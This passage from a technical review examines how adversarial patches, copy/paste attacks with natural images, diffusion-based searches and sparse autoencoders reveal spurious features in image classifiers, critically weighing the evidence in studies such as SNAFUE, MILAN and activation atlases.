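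They also tested whether the patches work when printed and photographed. They made 100 new disguised patches, printed the ten that had worked best, and photographed each next to each of nine household objects in turn, including a banana, a toaster and a pair of sunglasses. The classifier had labelled all nine objects correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half its value before printing. The standard deviation was 0.318, as large as the mean, so the effect varied greatly between photographs. They note that the 90 results are not independent, since they come from only ten patches and nine objects. The mean also describes the strongest patches, not typical ones, because only the best ten of 100 were printed. Still, printing and photographing a patch changes almost every pixel value, so the effect of these patches cannot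 depend on exact pixel values.

The team also tested how much the patches depend on one particular network. They optimised patches against a group of networks, including a vision transformer, and then tried them on a ResNet50 outside that group. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction gave a mean confidence in the target class above 0.1. Some of these features therefore exploit weaknesses that several networks share.

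### From coloured circles to a traffic light

A successful patch shows that the network associates something in the patch with the target class. The association may be harmless. When the target was "barbershop", the features contained the stripes of a barber's pole, a sensible thing for the network to have learned, but the same search also turned up a socially harmful association. Finding a fault requires identifying a feature that should not produce the label.

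Casper and colleagues generated class-universal features that made a network label bee photographs "fly", and looked through them for anything that resembled a natural object. They saw coloured circles, so they hypothesised that the network classifies bee features plus colourful balls as a fly. They then pasted photographs of traffic lights, which have coloured circles, into photographs of bees, and the label changed to "fly".

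The features that led to the traffic light hypothesis came from basic attacks without the disguise terms. The tests with 250 disguised patches therefore show that the general approach works, but they did not test those basic attacks.

When the source images showed traffic lights and the target was still "fly", the optimised features looked different, and the team pasted in bees. They do not claim that this case is necessarily an error worth reporting, since a bee looks something like a fly, but it shows that the features depend on the image around them.

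To find out whether a simpler tool would have given them the same idea, the researchers generated pictures that maximise the network's output for a single class, without using a source image. The pictures for "fly" contained little resembling a traffic light. They also found that pasting a blue object beside an Indian elephant could change the label to "African elephant", yet the pictures for "African elephant" contained no more blue than those for "Indian elephant". Including the source image in the search may therefore reveal errors that pictures of the target class alone do not, particularly when the two classes look alike. The evidence is a handful of pictures that the researchers compared by eye.

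The evidence for the traffic light itself is limited by how the examples were selected. For most of the attacks, including this one, the team tried up to ten natural patches. They then tested the patch on 50 images of the source class, displayed the six in which confidence in the target class rose most, and reported averages over those six. The effect could be weaker or absent in the other 44. Trying several patches also makes a lucky result more likely. If each patch had a 10% chance of looking convincing by luck, at least one of ten independent tries would do so about 65% of the time. The displayed cases establish that some traffic lights make this network classify some bees as flies, but not how often this happens, which must be known to call it a failure mode under the definition.

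The procedure also depends on who interprets the feature. Another person might have seen buttons or berries in the coloured circles, pasted those in, and concluded that the hypothesis was wrong. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept. They later automated the search for natural patches.

### The feature may work through a pattern people do not see

Casper and colleagues ask whether their features fool the network because of what a person can see in them or because of "hidden motifs". If hidden motifs are responsible, the coloured circles play no part in fooling the network, and the description "colourful balls" is wrong, however well the patch works.

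Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that standard datasets contain patterns that are highly predictive of the class but brittle and incomprehensible to people. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that such patterns count as real features, but it also describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans. A patch could therefore contain both coloured circles and a faint pattern of this kind that the network associates with "fly".

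The ablations show how this can happen. The pixel-level patches started as pictures from the generator, and the search then changed their pixels. Some of them kept what the authors call a "veneer-like resemblance" to an object of another class, although the pixel changes had made them effective. The finished semantic features have smoother patterns and more coherent objects, which makes a hidden pattern less likely but does not rule it out.

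One might think that training under random transformations solves the problem, because a faint pattern should not survive blurring and rotation. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, give evidence that this is only partly true. They attacked networks trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with faint changes to the pixels. They then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the attacked images at random:

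| Attacked images | Kept the wrong label | Returned to the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Attack built not to work on other networks | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Crawford and colleagues conclude that the ordinary attack mostly uses the predictive patterns in the data that Ilyas and colleagues described, whereas the other attack exploits irregular blind spots of one trained network. Training a feature under transformations should therefore stop it from exploiting a single network's blind spots, but it may still use the hidden predictive patterns. However, the networks had been trained with these same transformations, and the images were much smaller than ImageNet photographs, so the percentages may not apply to BigGAN patches on a ResNet50. Crawford and colleagues also expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds of attack.

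The boundary between visible and hidden is not sharp for people either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people guessed the labels machines had given adversarial images. People agreed with the machine well above chance for images made by two methods.

Pasting in a photograph of a real traffic light is a better test than further optimisation of whether the coloured circles in the optimised feature matter, because nobody had adjusted the photograph to fool the network. The team picked traffic lights because they have similar circles. If the circles had no effect on the network, there would be little reason to expect a traffic light to work better than any other object. A successful paste is therefore evidence that they do have an effect.

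This evidence is not conclusive. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described come from natural data, so an ordinary photograph can contain them too, and trying ten photographs gives ten chances to find one that does. A traffic light also has a dark rectangular case, and the pasted picture has an edge. Either of these, rather than the coloured circles, might push the label towards "fly". To separate these explanations, one could paste in many different photographs of traffic lights, drawings of traffic lights, loose coloured balls, and dark boxes without lights, and report the result for all 50 bees. If photographs and drawings both pushed the label towards "fly" and dark boxes did not, a hidden pattern would be a poor explanation.

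Even a complete set of such controls would show only how traffic lights affect this network. The optimised patch might still work for some other reason. This matters less for diagnosis than it seems, because once someone has used real objects to test whether the network classifies bees near traffic lights as flies, the answer no longer depends on the patch.

### Diffusion models in place of GANs

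Casper and colleagues expected their method to improve with better generators, and diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs for this purpose. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), the first diffusion-based attack on classifiers inverts a photograph to its latent code. It then backpropagates the classifier's loss through the denoising steps to adjust the code, while extra loss terms preserve the picture's structure. The survey treats this line of work mainly as a way to attack classifiers, not diagnose them.

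Even with a better generator, a search may not find a feature that people can describe. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) optimised the starting noise of a diffusion model to fool a classifier that tells generated pictures from real ones. The search succeeded in 164 of 200 attempts, each within 50 steps. The successful noise codes were scattered among the random codes from which the searches had started, so there was no obvious group of images to name. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), changes made with a diffusion model badly degraded a chest X-ray classifier's performance, while a clinician's reading stayed the same in 95.9% of the cases. This is strong evidence of a weakness in the classifier, but it doesn't show which visible feature to look for.

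Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, object that pasted patches do not fit the photograph around them and make unrealistic images. They generated whole pictures with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion instead, and adjusted both the starting noise and the internal representation of the text prompt. To find errors, they compared two classifiers $f$ and $g$ and searched for the image that maximises

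$$p_f(y \mid \text{image}) - p_g(y \mid \text{image})$$

for a chosen class $y$. Typical pictures of $y$ score poorly, because both classifiers recognise them, so the search moves towards pictures on which one of the two is probably wrong.

One of the classifiers was CLIP, which labelled each picture by comparing it with the text of the class names. The other was a conventional network trained on ImageNet. In the pictures where they disagreed most, CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and an ordinary spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". A person can easily see that these errors share a cause, which is that CLIP responds to parts of the class name. Augustin and colleagues then searched a very large collection of web images for real photographs that matched these descriptions, and CLIP made the same errors on them. These photographs serve the same purpose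 as the traffic light, with the advantage that nothing has been pasted into them.

However, checking against real photographs limits which errors a search can find. *DASH* (2025) searches automatically for objects that vision-language models wrongly detect in images. It counts an error as systematic only if a web collection contains enough similar real images. A rare combination of features could fail this requirement even if it causes an error every time.

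### Searching over words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of latent codes. A language model fills the gaps in a prompt, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier's output for the target class is used to score the words. Gradients pass back through the chain and change which words the language model chooses. A second model then captions 50 of the resulting images and writes a report on what the classifier seems to respond to. The search takes about ten minutes per class and needs no photographs.

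This partly answers the hidden-pattern objection, since a few dictionary words leave little room for a pattern that only the network can detect. The optimised words also work better than obvious prompts, at least for classes where the network relies on an incidental feature. Carnemolla and colleagues tested 30 ImageNet classes, half with features that human annotators had marked as spurious and half with features that belong to the object. They generated 100 pictures per class and counted those that activated the target. In the spurious half, an average of 63 pictures succeeded with the optimised words, compared with 43 with the class name alone. In the other half, the averages were 88 with the optimised words and 86 with the class name. Results varied widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 31 for the optimised words in the spurious half.

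To test whether the written reports were accurate, Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent cue from each report to the prompt, and the classifier's activation rose. This is the same kind of test as pasting in a traffic light, but the new pictures came from the same generator as the old ones, so any quirk of that generator could affect both.

*UNBOX* (2026) refines prompts using only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also works when the weights are secret. For "daisy", it showed that a classifier responded more to background vegetation than to the flower's shape. *HSFM* (2026) optimises CLIP's internal representation of an image and uses a diffusion model to draw the result. Its examples come from datasets with known biases, one of which the researchers strengthened to make the effect easier to see. The examples therefore confirm that the method can display a bias, but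 not that it can discover one.

DEXTER and UNBOX search for whatever raises the output for a class. They do not fix a source class, so a search on "fly" might not find an object that raises that output only when a bee is present.

### Sparse autoencoders

Another recent approach starts inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal values $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few components from a long list:

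$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, $a_i$ measures how strongly it is present, and most of the $a_i$ are zero. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained such a list of 30,000 components for CLIP, with at most 64 active at once. They estimated how much component $j$ contributes to an answer $y$ as

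$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

which approximates how much the output would fall if that component were set to zero. They then looked for images that CLIP confidently assigned to the wrong class, and flagged any component that contributed far more than it does for real members of the class.

Dreyer and colleagues inspected the flagged components by hand and counted over 220 failure cases. These came from four sources: words with two meanings, such as "crane"; writing in the picture; things that often accompany an object; and compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". The last kind resembles the "wooden spoon" error that Augustin and colleagues had found by optimising images, so two different methods point to the same weakness in CLIP. Dreyer's team measured how interpretable the components of one version of CLIP were. Most of the 17,455 that remained after excluding rarely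 active ones were hard to interpret, so this method also depends on what a person can recognise.

Dreyer and colleagues used constructed images to check their finding that, in a skin-lesion classifier built on a medical version of CLIP, a component for reddish backgrounds strongly favoured the answer "not melanoma". When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Both changes fit the idea that red counts as evidence against melanoma. A tint of any unfamiliar colour might also push every image towards the same answer, and a second tint of equal strength would have tested that. But after the team retrained the classifier with random variation along the red component, added red lowered its accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points instead of 21, which makes the red component the likelier cause.

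*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats such components as hypotheses for controlled experiments. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to do without the human reader by mapping how concepts inside a vision transformer feed into one another and automatically picking out those that influence a class but seldom belong with it. Its examples are spurious concepts for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a network trained on ImageNet. These sparse-autoencoder and concept-mapping methods find candidates among the concepts that a model already represents, rather than generating a new feature by optimisation as the search that produced the coloured circles did. An edited image can then test whether a candidate changes the label.

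## Copy/paste attacks with natural images

A copy/paste attack inserts one natural image into another so that the model misclassifies the result, as with the traffic light in the bee photograph. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) calls such examples "copy-paste" to distinguish them from pixel changes that people cannot see.

Choosing what to paste is the hard part. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target classes, and any photograph is a candidate for each pair. Early attacks narrowed the choice with interpretability tools, which describe what a network's internal values respond to. A person read the descriptions, guessed which object might cause an error, and pasted it in. A program automated the guessing in 2022.

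### A baseball beside a whale

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues studied InceptionV1, which won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet contest, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). An activation atlas is a map of the combinations of internal values that a network commonly produces. To make one, they ran a million training images through the network and recorded, for each image, the list of values at one random position in a chosen layer. They arranged these lists on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into cells, and averaged the lists in each cell. They then used optimisation to generate a picture that would produce each average, so a person browsing the map can see fur, water, wheels or text.

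For each list of values $h$, they also estimated how much it supports class $c$:

$$h \cdot \nabla_h\, l_c$$

Here $l_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before softmax, and the gradient measures how fast that score rises as each activation increases. Plotting the difference between two classes shows what the network uses to tell them apart.

When the team compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side seemed to show a shark's white teeth and pink mouth as well as the red stitching of a baseball. The network's values there also supported several kinds of ball, especially "baseball". So they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the label became "baseball". Only the first result is a failure, since the second picture does contain a large baseball.

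Carter and colleagues found two more cases in the same way. The network seemed to recognise a scuba diver's air tank with values it also used for steam locomotives, and it associated noodles with woks more than with frying pans. They then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the source class. The patches changed the label to the target class in about 40% of images, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared each patch with one of random noise, because covering part of an image might itself change the label.

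These rates are for patches that people designed after studying the network and choosing class pairs that looked promising on the map. The authors point out that many comparisons reveal no such patch, that they tested only one model, and that optimised patches work much more reliably.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Mu and Andreas started from single neurons in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, such as a corridor or a swimming hole. They took the last layer before the output, where the weight between a neuron and a class directly gives the neuron's contribution to that class. To describe a neuron, they marked the image regions where its value was in the top 0.5%, and compared these with regions that people had labelled with 1,105 concepts. The score for a neuron $n$ and a concept $C$ is the overlap of the two sets of regions:

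$$\text{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{|\,M_n \cap C\,|}{|\,M_n \cup C\,|}$$

where $M_n$ is the set of marked regions. Their new step was to let $C$ be a formula built with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". With formulas of up to ten concepts, the mean overlap rose from 0.059 to 0.099. This is still low, so the formulas leave much of what the neurons do unexplained.

They inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. These unrelated concepts suggest objects to paste into an image to change a network's prediction. For example, one neuron that supported the prediction "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, ResNet-18 changed its prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Three other networks trained on the same dataset did not make this error: AlexNet predicted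 "alcove", DenseNet-161 still predicted "corridor", and ResNet-50 predicted "igloo".

Another neuron responded to washing machines, laundromats and viaducts. When the team pasted washing machines onto an image of a forest path, three of the four networks classified it as "viaduct" and the fourth as "laundromat". Each published example uses a single scene, but the team varied the size and position of the pasted object. The igloo worked in most positions, while a baby's cradle that changed a street's label to "fire escape" worked less reliably. Very small pasted objects generally didn't change the label.

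Formulas can only use concepts that somebody has labelled in advance. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this restriction with MILAN, a program that describes neurons in ordinary phrases. For each neuron it takes the 15 images that activate the neuron most, masks everything except the active regions, and looks for the description $d$ that maximises

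$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $E$ is the set of masked images, $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ to describe an arbitrary neuron. Subtracting the second term penalises phrases that would fit almost anything. The team estimated both probabilities from about 60,000 descriptions that paid workers wrote for 20,000 neurons.

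To find neurons likely to cause errors, the researchers looked for neurons whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words. One neuron in a ResNet18 had a description that mentioned both animals and vehicles, and its weights favoured the answers "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers pasted objects of these kinds into three photographs that contained neither. With a military vehicle pasted in, the network answered "amphibian". The paper calls this answer completely unrelated to the pasted object, but ImageNet's full name for the class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle". The network had mistaken one kind of military vehicle for another, which is a much smaller error than mistaking a vehicle for an animal.

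In a larger experiment in the same paper, Hernandez and colleagues pasted words instead of objects. They trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images, then tested it on images with a random class name in the corner. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined, and deleting 13 of these neurons recovered 4.9 points of accuracy. The team used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting; when they didn't, the gain was 3.1 points. They had deliberately trained the network to have this fault, but the experiment shows that descriptions can locate the neurons behind an error well enough to repair part of it.

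### SNAFUE

All the attacks so far needed a person to read a picture or a phrase and think of an object. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. It uses an optimised patch as a template and looks for ordinary photographs that have a similar effect inside the network. For one source class and one target class, the procedure is as follows:

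1. Train 30 synthetic patches with a version of the semantic-feature attack, and keep the ten that work best.
2. Run these ten patches and a large collection of photographs through the network under test, and record the values in its last layer before the output. This list of values is the image's embedding.
3. Rank the photographs by how similar their embeddings are to those of the synthetic patches.
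4. Drop any photograph for which the network ranks the target class among its ten most likely labels.
5. Take the 300 most similar photographs that remain, paste each at random positions into 50 images of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class the most.

The similarity measure in the third step is the cosine between a photograph's embedding $u$ and a synthetic patch's embedding $v$:

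$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no active features in common. Before computing it, the program multiplies each feature $j$ of the synthetic embeddings by a weight

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the ten patches. A feature that all ten patches activate about equally keeps most of its weight, and one that varies widely among them drops out. The paper also describes a second weight, meant to give the more successful patches more influence. It multiplies a patch's whole embedding by one number, however, which leaves every cosine unchanged unless the number is zero. As described, it can therefore do little more than remove the least successful patch.

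The paper reports 265,457 candidate photographs, but the parts it lists add up to 245,457: 50,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, 100,000 from TinyImageNet, 57,500 from OpenSurfaces, 37,953 from Broden, and four trigger images for a separate test on implanted faults. The candidates need no labels.

Ranking by embedding greatly reduces the number of images to test. Pasting about 245,000 photographs into 50 source images would produce over 12 million test images for each pair of classes, while pasting 300 produces 15,000. The network has to embed the candidates only once, because the same embeddings can be used for every pair. The screening in the last step is still necessary, because a photograph that resembles a synthetic patch when it fills the whole picture may affect the network differently when pasted into a scene as a small square.

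Casper and colleagues measured a patch's success by how much more often the network gives the target label with the patch than without it:

$$\text{success} = P(\text{target} \mid \text{patched}) - P(\text{target} \mid \text{unpatched})$$

Suppose a network labels 4 of 50 envelopes "carton" before the paste and 30 after it. The success rate counts only the increase, so it is 52%, not 60%. Subtracting the original errors matters for classes that the network already confuses, and the team mostly tested such classes.

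### Results for similar classes

The team ran SNAFUE on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They first tried to reproduce the nine successful copy/paste attacks they knew of on ImageNet classifiers, three each from the activation atlas, the MILAN paper and the 2021 study with the bee and the traffic light. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, and in most cases the patches showed features similar to those people had picked. The atlas patches came from an InceptionV1 and the 2021 patches from a ResNet50, so at least some of these weaknesses are not specific to one network. But someone had already found a successful patch for each of the nine pairs. The team left out a tenth attack, the bees pasted into traffic light photographs, because the original examples had not produced the label "fly".

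For a broader search, they took each of the 1,000 classes as a source and the five classes that the network most confused with it as targets. They kept ten photographs for each of these 5,000 pairs, which gave 50,000 natural patches. Of these, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best patch reached that rate for 963 of the 5,000 pairs (19.3%, although the paper prints 19.5%). Those 963 pairs had between three and four such patches each on average, and the other pairs had none. Whether a patch works therefore seems to depend heavily on which two classes are involved.

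As a comparison, the team cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% reached the 50% mark, so photographs in which the network did not rank the target among its top ten labels did about two thirds as well as pictures of the target. This is a strong result for the search, but the comparison does not show how many patches would have worked without it. Because the last step keeps the best of many patches, some of the success would remain even if the embeddings were useless. Screening 300 photographs drawn at random from the same collection and keeping the best ten would show how much.

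The 10.4% also contrasts with the 2021 study, where similar crops hardly raised confidence in the target class. SNAFUE's patches were larger, the network already confused its class pairs, and only the best patches counted. These differences all make success more likely, so the two results do not conflict.

### Clothing and traffic

To test dissimilar classes, Casper and colleagues paired ten kinds of clothing, such as jeans and trench coats, with ten things found in traffic, such as fire engines and street signs. They had in mind self-driving cars that fail to recognise pedestrians, since clothing usually appears on a person.

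| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Class pairs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches at least 50% successful | 3,451 | 1 |
| Pairs with a patch that fooled the network on at least one source image | 4,999 | 87 |

Only one patch in a thousand reached 50%. The last row is less alarming than it looks, because one source image out of 50 is enough for a pair to count.

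A rough calculation shows why similar classes are so much easier. A ResNet18 averages its internal features over the whole image and then computes each class's number as a weighted sum of the averages. SNAFUE's patches measured 100 by 100 pixels in images of 256 by 256, so they covered about 15% of the area. If a patch contributes 15% of the average and the remaining scene contributes 85%, the target overtakes the source class when

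$$0.15\, g > 0.85\, m$$

where $m$ is the source's lead over the target in the original scene, and $g$ is the target's lead over the source in the patch alone. The patch must therefore favour the target about 5.6 times as strongly as the scene favours the source. Suppose the network gives an envelope 60% confidence as "envelope" and 20% as "carton". The lead $m$ is $\ln 3$, or 1.1, and the patch needs a $g$ of about 6. If the network gives a jersey 60% as "jersey" and 0.001% as "streetcar", $m$ is 11 and the patch needs a $g$ of about 61. (The calculation ignores that a patch may cover part of the source object, and that each internal feature depends on a wide area of the image.)

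The target class also has to score higher than every other class, including whatever the patch itself shows. This is comparatively easy for an envelope, because the scene already supports "carton", and a photograph of a cat only has to shift the label from "envelope" to "carton". For a jersey, nearly all the support for "streetcar" must come from the patch. A photograph that supports "streetcar" that strongly would probably have it among its ten most likely labels, so SNAFUE's filter would remove it. The poor result for clothing and traffic is therefore partly due to the requirement that the patch not look like the target, and a different search might not do much better.

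The synthetic patches did succeed on more than half of the source images for most of these pairs. The natural patches may have done worse because the photograph collection lacked the right objects, or because the synthetic patches work partly through hidden motifs that ordinary photographs seldom contain. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, cite concern about such motifs as one reason for turning to natural images. The gap between synthetic and natural patches is consistent with the hidden-motif explanation but does not prove it.

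SNAFUE picks photographs that resemble an optimised patch in the network's features, so it may also select natural patches that contain such motifs. When all ten patches for a pair show cats, the cat is the more likely cause. One could test this with new photographs of cats that the search had not selected.

### Associations from the data and quirks of the network

Casper and colleagues group their findings by the apparent source of the error. Some errors seem to come from biases in the training data. Pasting a cat next to an envelope makes the network classify the image as "carton", presumably because many of ImageNet's photographs of cartons show cats sitting in them. Pasting a young child next to a bicycle built for two makes it classify the image as "tricycle". In both cases, the network has learned a real pattern that does not define the class.

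Other errors seem to arise because the network represents different things in a similar way. Black and white birds push images towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab". Penguins and magpies have similar colouring to killer whales, though few photographs of killer whales contain them. The baseball and the shark's mouth are another example of this kind of error. The noodles and the wok are more like the cats, since Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

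The remedy depends on whether a failure comes from a bias in the data or a quirk of the network's representation. If the data is biased, any network trained on it is likely to share the fault, which one can correct by adding photographs of envelopes with cats. A quirk of representation might disappear when the same network is retrained from a different starting point. The SNAFUE paper assigns its cases to these two groups by judgement, but one could check the carton case by counting how often cats appear in the training photographs of cartons and of envelopes.

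Testing the same patch on other networks does not reliably show whether a mistake comes from the training data or from a fault in one network. When the water in a photograph was made bluer, several networks changed their answer from "swimming hole" to "grotto". Mu and Andreas attributed this shared mistake to bias in the training data, and they took the networks' disagreement about the igloo as a sign of a fault in one network. But three networks also answered "viaduct" in the washing machine example, and washing machines are unlikely to be common in photographs of viaducts. All three probably confuse a row of round doors with a row of arches. Networks trained on the same images can learn the same visual confusion even if the two things never appear together.

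### When the second object changes the right answer

A patch that fills 15% of a picture has almost two and a half times the area of the patches in the 2021 study, and when placed at random, it may hide much of the source object. If it covers the envelope, "envelope" is no longer a good answer.

Doubt about the original label matters less for a targeted attack, because SNAFUE counts only the target label. As with the bee that became a "fly", the answer "carton" is wrong for both the cat and the envelope. But a large patch also makes the cause of the error uncertain. If the cat causes the error by hiding the envelope's flap, a grey square of the same size might produce "carton" as well. The success rate subtracts errors on unpatched images, but not errors with a neutral patch, so it cannot distinguish the effect of the cat's appearance from the effect of covering the flap. The activation atlas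 study used noise patches to address this problem.

The reasoning fails when the target is nearly right for the pasted object. Casper and colleagues report that SNAFUE made the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants by pasting in photographs of African elephants. Although "Indian elephant" is wrong for both animals, the network correctly detected an elephant and confused two species that many people would also confuse, so the case reveals nothing about hippopotamuses. The filter was supposed to prevent this by dropping photographs that the network itself associates with the target. It evidently let these through, which shows the weakness of using the network under test to determine what a patch looks like.

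The military vehicle that became an "amphibian" has the same defect. Neither paper asked people to label the composites, and the SNAFUE paper does not estimate how many of its 3,451 successful patches resemble their targets. Many could when the two classes are similar, because a photograph of a third, related class is often the easiest way to change the model's prediction. A simple check would be to show people each patch alone and ask whether the target label describes it.

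### Patches that nobody can describe

Casper and colleagues list five ways the search can fail. For example, the patches may resemble the target, the collection may lack the right feature, or the search may miss a feature that is there. Screening more photographs improved the results, but producing more synthetic patches did not help much. In a test on 100 random pairs, 4 to 64 synthetic patches gave similar results, probably because the patches for a given pair tend to resemble one another. Using only a few patches therefore saves computation, but the search may find only one weakness in a pair that has several.

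The remaining two failures occur after a successful search. For some pairs, such as a damselfly source and a dragonfly target, the ten patches have nothing obvious in common. For others, the patches share several features, and inspection alone cannot show which one affects the network. In the patches that changed the classification from redbone to vizsla, both dog breeds, brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass each appeared several times. Pasting in a brown animal without the grass, and then the grass without the animal, could show which feature matters. Until someone does this kind of test, neither result counts as a failure mode.

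The team also tried to automate the description. They had BLIP, an image-captioning model, caption each of the ten patches for a pair, and then asked ChatGPT (version 3.5) to summarise what the captions had in common. They did this for five sets of patches:

| What the patches show | Automatic summary |
|---|---|
| Cats | Cats |
| Young children | Children and babies |
| Black and white birds | Birds |
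| Parallel lines | No clear common theme |
| Red or orange cars | Vehicles, mainly cars |

The summaries were right for the cats and the children, the two cases that the paper attributes to the training data. For the three quirks of representation, they missed the crucial colour or pattern. "Birds make the network answer killer whale" would be a false description, since most birds presumably would not. An obvious weakness of the method is that ChatGPT saw only the captions, and a caption for a photograph of a red car may not mention the colour. The authors concluded that a person was clearly better at the task.

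MILAN was built to describe what a set of images has in common, including colours and shapes, but it also makes mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN's dependence on a specially collected set of human descriptions limits it on other tasks. Later programs have not improved much on its scores. *DeViL* (2023) compared three captioning programs on MILAN's own data with BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored 0.362, a general captioning program called ClipCap 0.381, and DeViL 0.382. The task itself may be part of the difficulty, because the human descriptions collected for MILAN scored only 0.17 to 0.27 on the same measure when compared with one another, depending on the network. If three people describe the same set of images differently, a low score does not necessarily mean that a caption is wrong.

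### Networks with other designs

All these attacks were run on convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2016, and the percentages for SNAFUE come from a single ResNet18. Those percentages do not carry over to vision transformers. The calculation above assumes that a patch covering 15% of the image contributes about 15% of the final average, but a transformer learns how much weight to give each region, so a patch could matter far more or far less than its size suggests.

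The methods are less tied to one architecture. SNAFUE needs gradients to train its synthetic patches and an internal layer to take embeddings from, and a transformer provides both. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe neurons in a vision transformer, although they made their pasted examples with a ResNet18. Research on describing neurons with logical formulas has also continued, for example in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). Any neuron that responds to two unrelated things is a candidate for the igloo test.

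Vision-language models would need a different measure of success, because they can mention both the envelope and the cat rather than having to choose one label. One could ask the model whether the picture contains a carton, and count how often the answer changes from no to yes when the cat is added. A yes would be an error even if the cat covered most of the envelope.

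## Adversarial pivotal tuning

Adversarial pivotal tuning (APT) uses an image generator to alter a photograph so that it fools a classifier. It first inverts the photograph, which means finding an input from which the generator approximately reproduces it, and then adjusts the generator's weights to fool the classifier. Because the whole photograph passes through the generator, APT can alter a texture or remove a detail without inserting anything. This avoids two problems with pasting an object into a photograph, which leaves a seam and can add a second correct label. The idea of adjusting the weights comes from a method for editing portraits.

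### The trade-off in inversion

*Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (Roich, Mokady and colleagues, 2021) uses StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic portraits, to edit photographs of real faces. StyleGAN converts its random input into a style code $w$, a list of 512 numbers that controls every layer of the generator. Moving $w$ in a suitable direction turns the head or makes the face older. But a single style code rarely reproduces a real photograph exactly, and the closest match may look like a different person.

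One remedy is to give each layer its own style code. This extended space, called $W+$, gives better reconstructions than the original space $W$, but it includes combinations of codes that the generator never met in training, so edits work less well there. Roich and colleagues tested this on 1,000 portraits, and added their own method, pivotal tuning:

| Inversion method | Perceptual distance from the photograph | Head rotation from the same edit |
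|---|---|---|
| One style code ($W$) | 0.40 | 15.0° |
| A code for each layer ($W+$) | 0.34 | 11.2° |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.09 | 14.9° |

Pivotal tuning keeps the easily edited code and changes the generator instead. The authors compare it to throwing a dart and then moving the board to make up for a near miss. They first find the best code in $W$, which they call the pivot, $w_p$. Then they hold $w_p$ fixed and adjust the generator's weights to minimise

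$$L_{pt} = L_{\text{LPIPS}}(x, x_p) + \lambda\, L_2(x, x_p)$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $x_p$ is the image that the retuned generator makes from $w_p$. $L_2$ measures differences between pixels. LPIPS is the perceptual distance in the table, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them.

Changing the weights also changes the images that the generator makes from other codes. To limit this, Roich and colleagues add a locality term, $L_R$. At each step they draw a random code $w_z$ and move a fixed distance $\alpha$ from the pivot towards it:

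$$w_r = w_p + \alpha\, \frac{w_z - w_p}{\|w_z - w_p\|_2}$$

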